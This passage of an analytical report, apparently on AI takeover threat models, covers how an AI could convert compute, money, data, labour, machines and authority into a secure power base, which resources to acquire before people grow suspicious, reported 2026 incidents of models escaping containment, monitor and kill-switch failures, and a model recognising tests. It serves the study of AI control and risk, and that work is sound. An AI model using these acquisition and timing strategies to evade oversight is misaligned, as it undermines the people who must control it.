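The true rate could be much higher or lower, because nobody has studied how people behave when they hold property for an AI. An ally who didn't know who he was working for would have less to report, but he would have no particular reason to stay when a bank or tax inspector started asking questions.

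Karnofsky expects that a base of this kind could eventually become strong enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. An AI with such a base would hold its resources securely. But small countries have armies, treaties and citizens who will fight for them. An AI that began with a rented warehouse and a few helpers would have to acquire comparable protection while any of those helpers could still report it to the authorities.

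## How easily can one resource be turned into another?

An AI would have to exchange resources it has for ones it lacks to get from a rented warehouse to a secure base. The conversion rate is how much of one resource it can get for a given amount of another, after losses and delay. Over a series of conversions, losses compound and delays add up. For example, a traveller who changes $1,000 into pounds and back, paying a 3% fee each time, ends up with about $941.

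Suppose the shipping firm's AI finds an email that saves the firm $5,000 on a delivery. A month later, the firm adds a fifth of the saving to the AI's budget. The AI uses that $1,000 to rent a forklift, which arrives two weeks later. The AI has turned data into the use of a machine, but this took six weeks, and the firm kept four-fifths of the saving.

### Thirty possible conversions

Six resources give 30 possible conversions. In the table, a conversion counts if the AI obtains the second resource or no longer needs it, for example when copies of a model do work that the firm would have hired people to do. "Fast" means days or weeks, "slow" means months or more, and "blocked" means that no ordinary legal route leads directly from one resource to the other. The ratings are rough judgements that assume modest amounts and a principal who signs the contracts.

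| From | To compute | To money | To data | To human labour | To machines | To authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | – | Fast | Fast | Fast | Blocked | Slow |
| Money | Fast | – | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Data | Blocked | Slow | – | Blocked | Blocked | Slow |
| Human labour | Slow | Fast | Fast | – | Slow | Slow |
| Machines | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast | – | Blocked |
| Authority | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | – |

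Many of these ratings have exceptions. Copies of a model can replace people only in work done on a screen, and a machine can replace them only at tasks it was built for. The owner of the shipping firm could buy a controlling stake in a carrier, which would give her authority over its staff, but she couldn't buy the post of harbour master.

Many resources that can't be exchanged directly can be exchanged through money. A cloud company won't accept a customer list as payment for chips, but a firm with such a list can use it to make sales and pay for the chips with the proceeds.

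### Compute into money

In a 2025 example from Epoch AI, a programmer earns $50 to $100 for an hour spent debugging some code. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 would do the same job for $1 to $10, so each dollar spent on tokens replaces $5 to $100 of wages. Claude Fable 5.2's tokens cost four times as much, so if it used the same number of tokens, each dollar would replace only $1.25 to $25 of wages. Fable can also do jobs that GPT-5 could not, and those jobs may be worth much more.

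A company with its own chips can rent them out, sell the tokens they produce, or sell work done with those tokens. Renting out an H100 brings in about $3 an hour at late-2026 prices. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI imply that one H100 produced about 1.65 million tokens an hour, which would have sold for about $16.50 at GPT-5's price. Those tokens would also have been enough for 1.65 to 16.5 hours of debugging, for which programmers would have earned roughly $80 to $1,650.

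The company earns more per chip by selling finished work than by renting the chips out, but it has to find many more buyers. One customer can rent a thousand chips for a year. To keep the same chips busy with debugging, the company would need customers with millions of hours of debugging to be done. Real businesses run by AI have mostly failed at finding customers, so an AI that controlled some chips might do better to rent them out than to sell finished work.

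The rate at which one resource converts into another can also change quickly. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% between late August and the end of November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that rented B200s and sold tokens at Anthropic's prices would have had to sell almost three times as many tokens per chip to keep the same ratio of sales to rent. More efficient models may have supplied some of that increase.

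### Money into compute

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly rents for four Nvidia chips, which we can use to calculate how many hours of chip time the shipping AI could rent within its $5 million purchasing limit.

| Chip | Rent per hour, November 28, 2026 | Number that $5 million would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 193 |
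| H200 | $6.88 | 83 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 60 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 53 |

These prices are uncertain. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that one index put the B300 at only $7.19 four days earlier, 7% less than at the end of October but 58% more than a year before. Indexes can differ because some track completed deals and others track advertised prices. For the H100 in mid-October, the price was $2.74 in completed deals and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

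By Epoch's median estimate, one H100 supported about 15 digital workers in 2025, so the 193 H100s would run about 2,800 workers for a year, at about $1,800 each. Given Epoch's interval, the number could be anywhere from 160 to 120,000. The shipping AI would also need a model to run. It would have to use one whose developer publishes the parameters, which OpenAI doesn't do for GPT-5.

A small renter can usually start within days, but a large one may wait much longer. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon has already sold most of the capacity it offers under large long-term contracts through 2027, and part of 2028. It reserves some for hourly customers, though some of them say they have trouble getting it. Buying chips isn't quicker, since new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to Stan.

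A wait that long sets a buyer back if they are in a race. The world's computing capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, so chips that arrive after 26 weeks make up only 54% as large a share of the total as they would today, and chips that arrive after 40 weeks only 39%.

share on arrival ÷ share today = 1 ÷ 3.4^(weeks of waiting ÷ 52)

Some sellers have more chips than they can rent out. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before publication. In November the US extended its chip controls to data centres in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, that rent to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia then began offering spare capacity to American customers. SpaceX cut its rents for small groups of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh says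 big customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about the new price.

These reports are compatible because Amazon's figures mostly cover large commitments for future years, while the excess is in chips available now. A buyer who can take over another customer's lease may avoid the queue. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. Renting all 50,000 would cost about $250,000 an hour and use up the shipping AI's whole purchasing limit in 20 hours.

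A buyer's nationality can matter even more than how much money they have. Stan reports that a server with B300 chips costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Such a server usually holds eight chips, so the price is up to about $425,000 per chip. An American customer could rent a B300 at $7.19 an hour for almost seven years with that money.

### Money into machines

The time a robot takes to repay its price is

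payback time = price ÷ value of the work it does per year

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces workers who cost $30 an hour. Its work is worth $5,040 a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar assume that a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months.

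| Example | Price | Value of work per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | $30,000 | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| Davidson and Hadshar | $100,000 | $240,000 | 22 weeks |
| Davidson and Hadshar's robot at the lower price | $30,000 | $240,000 | 6.5 weeks |
| The $30,000 robot working 40 hours a week | $30,000 | $62,400 | 25 weeks |

The assumed price explains most of the gap. The value of a year's work differs by no more than 10% between the two examples, and changing only the price reduces 22 weeks to 6.5.

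The lower price is plausible for the hardware. Binder points out that a humanoid uses parts similar to a car's and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if companies make as many humanoids as cars. Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000.

The value of the work is much less certain. Both calculations are for robots that can do whatever a person does, controlled by AI that doesn't exist yet. If a robot did only a fifth of a person's work, as many current humanoids might, the $30,000 machine would take 30 weeks to earn back its price. Neither calculation subtracts the cost of electricity, repairs or the compute needed to run the AI. If those costs came to $10 an hour, even a robot that did all of a person's work would take nine weeks.

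Payback times would also change once many buyers noticed them. Binder expects investors to first bid up the price of machine tools and construction work, making robots more expensive. Later, as robots became common, nobody would pay $30 an hour for work that a robot does for $5. The best returns would go to whoever started early, as with freelance work and trading.

### When one input can replace another

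An AI that can't buy more of a scarce resource may still manage by using more of something else. Economists often describe this with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution stays constant:

output = [w × K^r + (1 − w) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K and L are the amounts of two inputs, such as compute and labour, measured as multiples of their starting amounts. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much K counts compared with L. Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, and r is an exponent calculated from it. If σ is 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use output = K^w × L^(1 − w) instead.

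Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and K increases a hundredfold while L stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Calculation | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5) | About 2 times |
| 1 | 100^0.5 | 10 times |
| 2 | (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)^2 | About 30 times |

The differences grow as K increases further. If K rises a millionfold, output rises about 250,000 times at an elasticity of 2, and 1,000 times at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5 it still only doubles, because the fixed amount of L limits it. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Ovens and bakers are strong complements, since no number of bakers can bake a loaf without an oven.

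### Labour and compute in AI research

The same question matters for AI research, where extra AI researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. How much they speed up progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers who design better experiments may need fewer of them. But they still have to test their ideas, and some ideas work only in large models.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When an input becomes cheaper, buyers use more of it, especially if it is a good replacement for the alternative. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would double its compute per employee with an elasticity of 1 and quadruple it with an elasticity of 2.

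Two models fitted to the same data gave very different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The first measures research compute by the amount of calculation, and its elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute were good substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and its elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

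The models give different results because computation became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Between 2014 and 2024 the price of a given amount of computation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labour. But their largest AI models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If labour could replace such experiments, the companies should have shifted their spending towards staff, but they spent a growing share on compute.

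Which of the two models is better depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large AI models. If they always did, a company could test its ideas with little compute however large its best AI model became, and the first model would be more accurate. Whitfill and Wu allow small experiments to stand in for large ones, but only at a fixed ratio of sizes, so the experiments in their second model still have to grow with the largest AI models.

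The data are also weak. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is a particular problem for the second model, because it makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same for every company in every year.

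A later estimate puts the ratio far higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products, a ratio of nine to one. However, the two sources may distinguish experiments from training differently. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the estimated elasticities, but one that changed over time could.

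The answer affects whether there could be a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without any more chips. Whitfill and Wu reason that this is possible if the elasticity is above 1 and new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually limits the research, unless each discovery makes the next one so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion. They consider that exception fairly implausible.

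Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between different research tasks but doesn't estimate the elasticity between labour and compute. In its model, AI relieves a shortage of human researchers by learning to do more of their tasks. The model leaves out experiments, though the paper notes that compute for them could be a bottleneck.

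Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. As a simpler measure, they suggest how much research productivity rises when AI models improve by one point on Epoch's capabilities index. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point had added about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this figure was rising.

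The twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which Davidson took as evidence against the strongest form of this bottleneck, makes an elasticity of zero unlikely but is consistent with many other values. If labour and compute had equal weight, compute for experiments stayed the same, and labour caused the whole speed-up, labour would have had to grow 3.3-fold at an elasticity of 2, fourfold at 1, or about a hundredfold at 0.5. In the last case, adding more labour would provide almost no further speed-up.

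To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much AI labour the company had added. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research. They ask the companies to publish this data and a breakdown of their spending on experiments.

### Taking from the weak first

Some conversions are possible only above a minimum size. Half a chip factory, for instance, makes no chips. An AI with few resources might have to start with small gains and use them to make larger ones.

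Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, describes such a climb in an economic model that he first posted in 2017. Everyone in the model has a certain strength, and anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns. An AI that wants only to make paperclips starts with no strength and no resources. It can buy strength, but more strength costs more. To keep climbing, it needs the following to be true at every level of strength:

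resources held by everyone weaker than the AI > cost of being slightly stronger

Since the AI begins with nothing, its first step can't require any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI first persuading people or trading services with them.

For example, suppose there are five merchants, and the stronger ones are also richer.

| Merchant | Wealth | Total cost of becoming strong enough to take it |
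|---|---|---|
| Weakest | $4,000 | $0 |
| Second | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Third | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Strongest | $40,000 | $28,000 |

The AI takes $4,000 from the weakest merchant, spends $3,000 on strength and takes $5,000 from the second. It now has $6,000 but needs to spend $7,000 more on strength before it can take anything from the third. It is stuck, even though the five merchants together own $79,000 and the strength to take it all costs only $28,000. If the AI had started with $1,000, it could have taken everything.

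A small difference in starting resources can therefore decide whether an AI gets any further. A loan would make up the difference, so this obstacle matters much less to an AI that works for a rich company than to one acting alone.

The model leaves out most of what would stop an AI in practice. Its people can't form coalitions, so the three richest merchants never combine against the AI after it takes resources from the other two. They also don't report the AI to the police. The model treats every gain as a seizure, but an AI that grew by honest trade would leave its customers better off and might face little resistance.

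Gans then argues that a paperclip AI would choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised AIs with goals of their own. The paperclip AI would have the same trouble controlling its creations as people have controlling AI. An AI built to gain power would soon be stronger than its maker and could take its maker's resources, so a maker that understood this would never switch it on.

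This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals. An AI might also gain power without building anything smarter, by renting chips to run more copies of itself or by accepting more authority from its principal. The condition for climbing is more useful because it applies however the AI gains power.

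### What converts widely

Authority turns into other resources more easily than any other resource in the table. With the right signature, the shipping firm could obtain rented chips, a bank transfer, customer records, temporary staff and a forklift by the end of the week. But the AI can use its authority only for things the firm might plausibly want, and whatever it obtains belongs to the firm. No other resource converts quickly into authority, because people have to decide to grant it.

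An AI can quickly get at least some private data with any of the other five resources, but it can't quickly turn private data into any of them. A stolen design is of little use to somebody without a factory, and few honest companies would buy it. However, the most valuable data may not be for sale. The Information reported in a late-2026 headline that Anthropic wanted drug data and biotech companies didn't want to provide it.

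Money converts easily to and from the other resources, though buying machines and authority takes time. Compute is nearly as flexible for a company that can sell its output, but an AI with plenty of chips and no bank account would need a partner to make the first sale. Machines earn money mainly by doing the job they already do. A warehouse robot can carry another company's boxes for a fee, but selling the robot might recover only a fraction of its purchase price.

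More money or compute also does little to speed up some slow conversions. In Utah, for example, a thousand extra chips would not have brought Nolla's acne AI its first 100 patients any sooner.

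## Which resources can wait, and which get harder to acquire once people are alert?

Nolla's AI has to treat 100 patients before Utah loosens its checks, and the state can end the pilot at any time. An AI can quickly lose this kind of authority after taking a long time to build it. Chips will probably still be available to rent next year, and a resource that is easy to get later adds little to a starting position, however useful it is.

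Suspicion makes the difference larger. Suppose the shipping firm's staff raise an alarm about its AI. How much the AI gains from already holding an asset is then

gain from holding it early = share kept after the alarm − share still obtainable after the alarm

The AI gains nothing by collecting passwords before the firm is alert, because the firm can cancel them all and nobody will issue new ones. The AI would keep its copy of a port's public timetable, but getting it early also gains nothing, because anyone can download one later. If 90% of the firm's customer records had already leaked to outside computers when the firm locked the rest, the AI would gain the full 90% by having acted early. The firm can therefore leave part of its password defence until it has a reason to worry, but it has to protect its files beforehand.

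### A ranking by timing

How much harder a resource becomes to acquire once people are alert depends on whether others can see the acquisition, how many suppliers there are, whose consent it needs and how fast people can block it. The table runs, by rough judgement, from the resources that can best wait to those that an alarm affects most.

| Resource | Visible to others? | Suppliers | Consent needed | Time to block new supply |
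|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Partly, through payment records | Millions of customers | Buyers, and a bank that checks identity | Hours to days |
| Rented chips | To the supplier | Many, but five companies own most of the chips | The supplier | Hours |
| Machines | Yes | Many makers, but few of humanoids | The owner, sometimes a regulator | Seconds for one fleet, far longer for all |
| New data centres | Yes, years ahead | Few chipmakers | Towns, utilities, regulators | Weeks to months |
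| Private data | Rarely | Often a single holder | Whoever holds it | Minutes, for anything not yet copied |
| Audience | Yes | A few large services | Every user | Hours |
| Credentials | To IT staff | The principal | The principal | Minutes |
| Delegated authority | Partly | The principal | The principal and everyone who has to obey | Minutes to weeks |

The lowest-ranked resources depend on trust, which is the first thing people lose when they are alarmed. Money ranks first because a customer who pays for a finished job may not care who did it. The order would be different for a government using AI, because it could keep its legal authority through a scandal in which an AI acting alone would lose everything.

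### Passwords, fingerprints and data centres

In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Officials could reset every password in the system within days, but they had no way to change people's fingerprints.

People notice plans for large data centres, and many oppose them. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, not about an AI seeking power, so new data centres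 are hard to build even when nobody is worried about that.

Construction is also slow. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND (Sytsma, 2026), uses building times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. If a town refuses a new site today, that won't affect anyone's computing power for at least a year. Existing sites keep running, and their chips become more valuable if new ones are scarce, so local opposition may help the companies that built early.

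### What OpenAI tightened in 2026

By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems. An OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta's model hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test wrongly, and that US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

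OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first response. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused some training for two weeks and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody needs them.

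OpenAI also added monitoring, which needed roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, so a research project running models on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor picking up worrying activity. If the staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were supposed to pause the work.

The procedure failed on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access during a training task that didn't allow it. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, staff were confused about whether to pause it, and somebody shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed.

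On September 26 OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its newest models, according to 罗. It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In October the company said it would end internet access for its leading models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

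OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system that can stop the output of any model running in the company's research within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models if Control Room breaks down. At 45 tokens a second, a copy produces about 1,600 tokens in 35 seconds, which is three minutes of human thought at the pace Epoch used. Over two and a half hours, it produces about 400,000 tokens, or more than 13 hours of thought.

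Those 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the run, so the faster switch would make little difference if the decision still took an hour. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed this delay for one kind of incident, with work stopping automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

| Resource | Effect of OpenAI's research controls |
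|---|---|
| Internet access in training | Ended for the leading models |
| Credentials | Fewer standing privileges |
| Compute | Paused for days or weeks, then available under closer monitoring |
| Private data | Harder to reach from research systems, but no recall of anything already copied |
| Money, machines and audience | Little direct effect |
| Authority granted by customers | Little direct effect |

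The controls came fastest and were strictest for resources inside OpenAI's own research systems. The company kept its chips, money and audience of close to a billion people, but compute became harder to use in one lasting way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. If that became a rule, chips alone would no longer be enough to train a leading model.

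People outside OpenAI could respond to an incident only after they heard about it. According to 罗, Australia's prime minister complained that an OpenAI agent had entered a system connected to the national health insurance scheme in June and that OpenAI had not told the government until September.

### RAND's robot insurgency

OpenAI could act quickly because it owned the systems and knew whose model was responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) studied a much harder case in *Infinite Potential*. From spring 2025, they ran the same two-hour exercise four times, with players acting as the president's top national security advisers. Of the 50 places, seven went to current or former senior US officials, 10 to other current or former government staff, and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

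In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody knows.

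The players struggled most with who was responsible, because the possible answers required incompatible responses. If China had done it, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They could agree on a few steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

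The players also didn't know what to switch off. No one had a list of the most vulnerable systems, and they doubted that the government could shut down so many machines, which belonged to many companies and often came from abroad. A shutdown would do serious economic damage. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. In the second half, the players had to guess what the AI wanted, since it never communicated with them.

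An exercise like this is useful for finding decisions that officials haven't prepared for. It provides no evidence about how likely such an attack is, or whether AI agents could spread that far. RAND also wrote both halves in advance, so the exercise can't show whether a faster shutdown in the first half would have prevented the second.

The speed of a defensive response may depend heavily on who owns the robots. One company can stop its own robots in seconds, but a government dealing with thousands of owners might need days just to find out which robots to stop, and the AI would be able to use them in the meantime.

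### When do rivals catch up?

A company or state using AI loses little by waiting if early leads fade, but a lot if they grow. Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

Better AI is easier to put to use, and wider use helps its developers improve it. Imitation by the follower works against both gaps. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead keeps growing when

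β × ρ > a × b

Here β is how strongly wider use improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases use, and a and b are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise fade. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9, and a and b are both 0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and a and b are both 0.25. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

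Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower eventually caught up in only 20 to 24% of them, whether the leader's head start lasted 3 months or 24 months. A longer head start mainly widened the gap in the simulations where it grew. With fast-moving investment, the share of simulations in which the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years rose from 46% to 62%.

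These percentages depend on which values the study allowed, so they are not forecasts. The rate at which a lead in quality changes by itself could range from −0.3 to 0.5 a year. A positive rate means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, which in this model guarantees that the gap grows. About 62% of that range is positive, so the follower was bound to fall behind in most of the simulations. In the rest, the follower caught up more than half the time.

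Early action by the follower also worked better than stronger action later. A follower could wait until the leader was five times richer, then restrict the leader's access to chips and ability to expand as strongly as the model allowed. When AI did not speed up its own improvement, this late response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. When AI did speed up its own improvement, the late response prevented the gap in only 12% of such cases, while early action prevented it in about a quarter.

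The model leaves out alliances and assumes that people keep control of their AI, so we can learn little from it about an AI pursuing its own aims. For a company or state, the value of early compute in the model depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI already does this to some extent, which strengthens the case for acquiring compute early.

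### Would warning signs be enough?

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect early warnings to help. Weaker AI systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where people can catch them. A frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements that would have seemed impossible a month earlier. Nuclear accidents, for example, led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors than they might have.

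Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough, because a quick fix may only hide the problem. If a developer penalises a model for lying, the model may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so incidents could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. Some developers may carry on even when everybody knows the risk. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which scientists broadly agreed on in the 1980s and governments still haven't solved.

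The events of 2026 support both sides. Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had slowed its own research at considerable cost, and by September its chief executive was among the industry leaders calling for a general slowdown. But the new safeguards failed two months after the incident that prompted them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the monitoring relies partly on reading the models' written reasoning, which research has found is not always an accurate account of their motives. OpenAI says it designs its training to avoid teaching models to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

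The incidents were also fairly easy to recognise as warnings. The September model was trying to complete its task and had no apparent plan to gain lasting power. An AI waiting for a better opportunity might produce no incident.

Karnofsky had this possibility in mind when he drew a comparison with sudden revolutions in his blog, Cold Takes, and the Iranian revolution is some evidence for it. In an August 1978 assessment, the CIA concluded that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The Shah fled five months later.

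The comparison has a weakness, because a developer can put the same model through thousands of simulated opportunities to seize power and examine its internal activity each time, while no government can copy its citizens to test how they would behave in an uprising. That advantage shrinks if the model recognises the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the blackmail scenario. It also depends on monitors covering the right places. After September 20, according to 罗, OpenAI found earlier attempts to contact outside services that its monitoring had failed to flag correctly, and one of the relevant monitors had excluded that training environment.

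## Is compute or physical action the tighter constraint?

Software is much easier to copy than robots are, so a developer can run a model through thousands of simulations. A company that has finished training a model can start a million copies almost at once, but it would need years to build a million robots for them to control.

People who study AI disagree about whether compute or physical action is the tighter constraint. Some think that enough copies of a capable AI would soon find or build whatever bodies they needed, so compute would be the limit on what AI can do. Others expect machines, and the people who keep them working, to be the limit for decades. If they are right, adding chips would mean more AIs waiting to use the same machines.

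### Could enough thinking obtain bodies?

On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous without bodies. He says they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He asks readers to imagine highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation here but can act only through the internet. They are about as numerous as the people on Earth and are multiplying fast. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about AI systems in the same position.

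With their own farms and power stations, the people on the other planet could wreck Earth's economy without going hungry. AI systems lack that independence because they run on chips and electricity that people on Earth supply.

Binder's more detailed argument starts with remote jobs, some of which require real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to predict how objects move. An AI that could do every remote job would therefore have the skills to learn to operate most machines, just as a person can learn to drive a crane. The machines have long been good enough for skilled work. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to operate on patients. A machine that can do skilled work with a person at the controls needs only a better controller to do the same work alone.

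Binder also asked what work an economy would need if its only purpose were to build more machines. It could do without waiters, lawyers and most doctors. He divided the remaining jobs into tasks, using US data on what workers in each occupation do.

| What the task requires | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no longer needed), or a remote worker | More than half |
| Operating a vehicle or other machine | 6% |
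| Looking, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
| Moving around and using hands | 33% |

About half of the hands-on work takes place in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18% is maintenance and repair, which is especially hard to automate because no two breakdowns are quite alike. Binder guesses that today's engineers would be unable to automate only a few percent of all the tasks if they had an AI as capable as a person to control the machines. The hardest tasks would be handling floppy things like cables and working by feel in places people can't see into.

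The shares depend on how Binder sorted the tasks, and they measure time rather than importance. An electrician might spend two-thirds of her day reading plans and taking measurements, but the building has no power until she connects the wires.

Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do whatever machines can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. By the same reasoning, if machines could do none of the third of work that is hands-on, production could grow only about threefold. The argument also depends on workers being willing to help. A company could pay them, but an AI acting against people might have trouble finding electricians who would work for it.

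### The trouble with hands

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that companies were training their robots on the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoids, planned to teach manual skills mainly from videos of people's hands. Videos show how fingers move but don't record what they feel, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

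Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled with them and took about four times as long.

Brooks also disputes the expectation that large amounts of data will solve the problem, as they did for speech recognition and image labelling. He argues that engineers had spent decades learning to record sounds and pictures so that people could make sense of them later, but nobody has developed a comparable way to record and replay touch. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeated a prediction he first made in March 2025 that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

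The match experiment also supports the other side, because the woman did light the match. A robotics researcher who commented on Brooks's post was impressed that she needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without touch after a lifetime of relying on it. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch.

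In reply to a similar comment, Brooks said that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the jobs. Binder expects that restructuring. An engineer can bolt a welding torch to a machine's arm so the machine doesn't have to grip it, and a new factory can use parts that click together. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Brooks is mainly attacking the idea that humanoids will soon do human jobs without any changes to those jobs. He expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many with wheels and simple grippers. His company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

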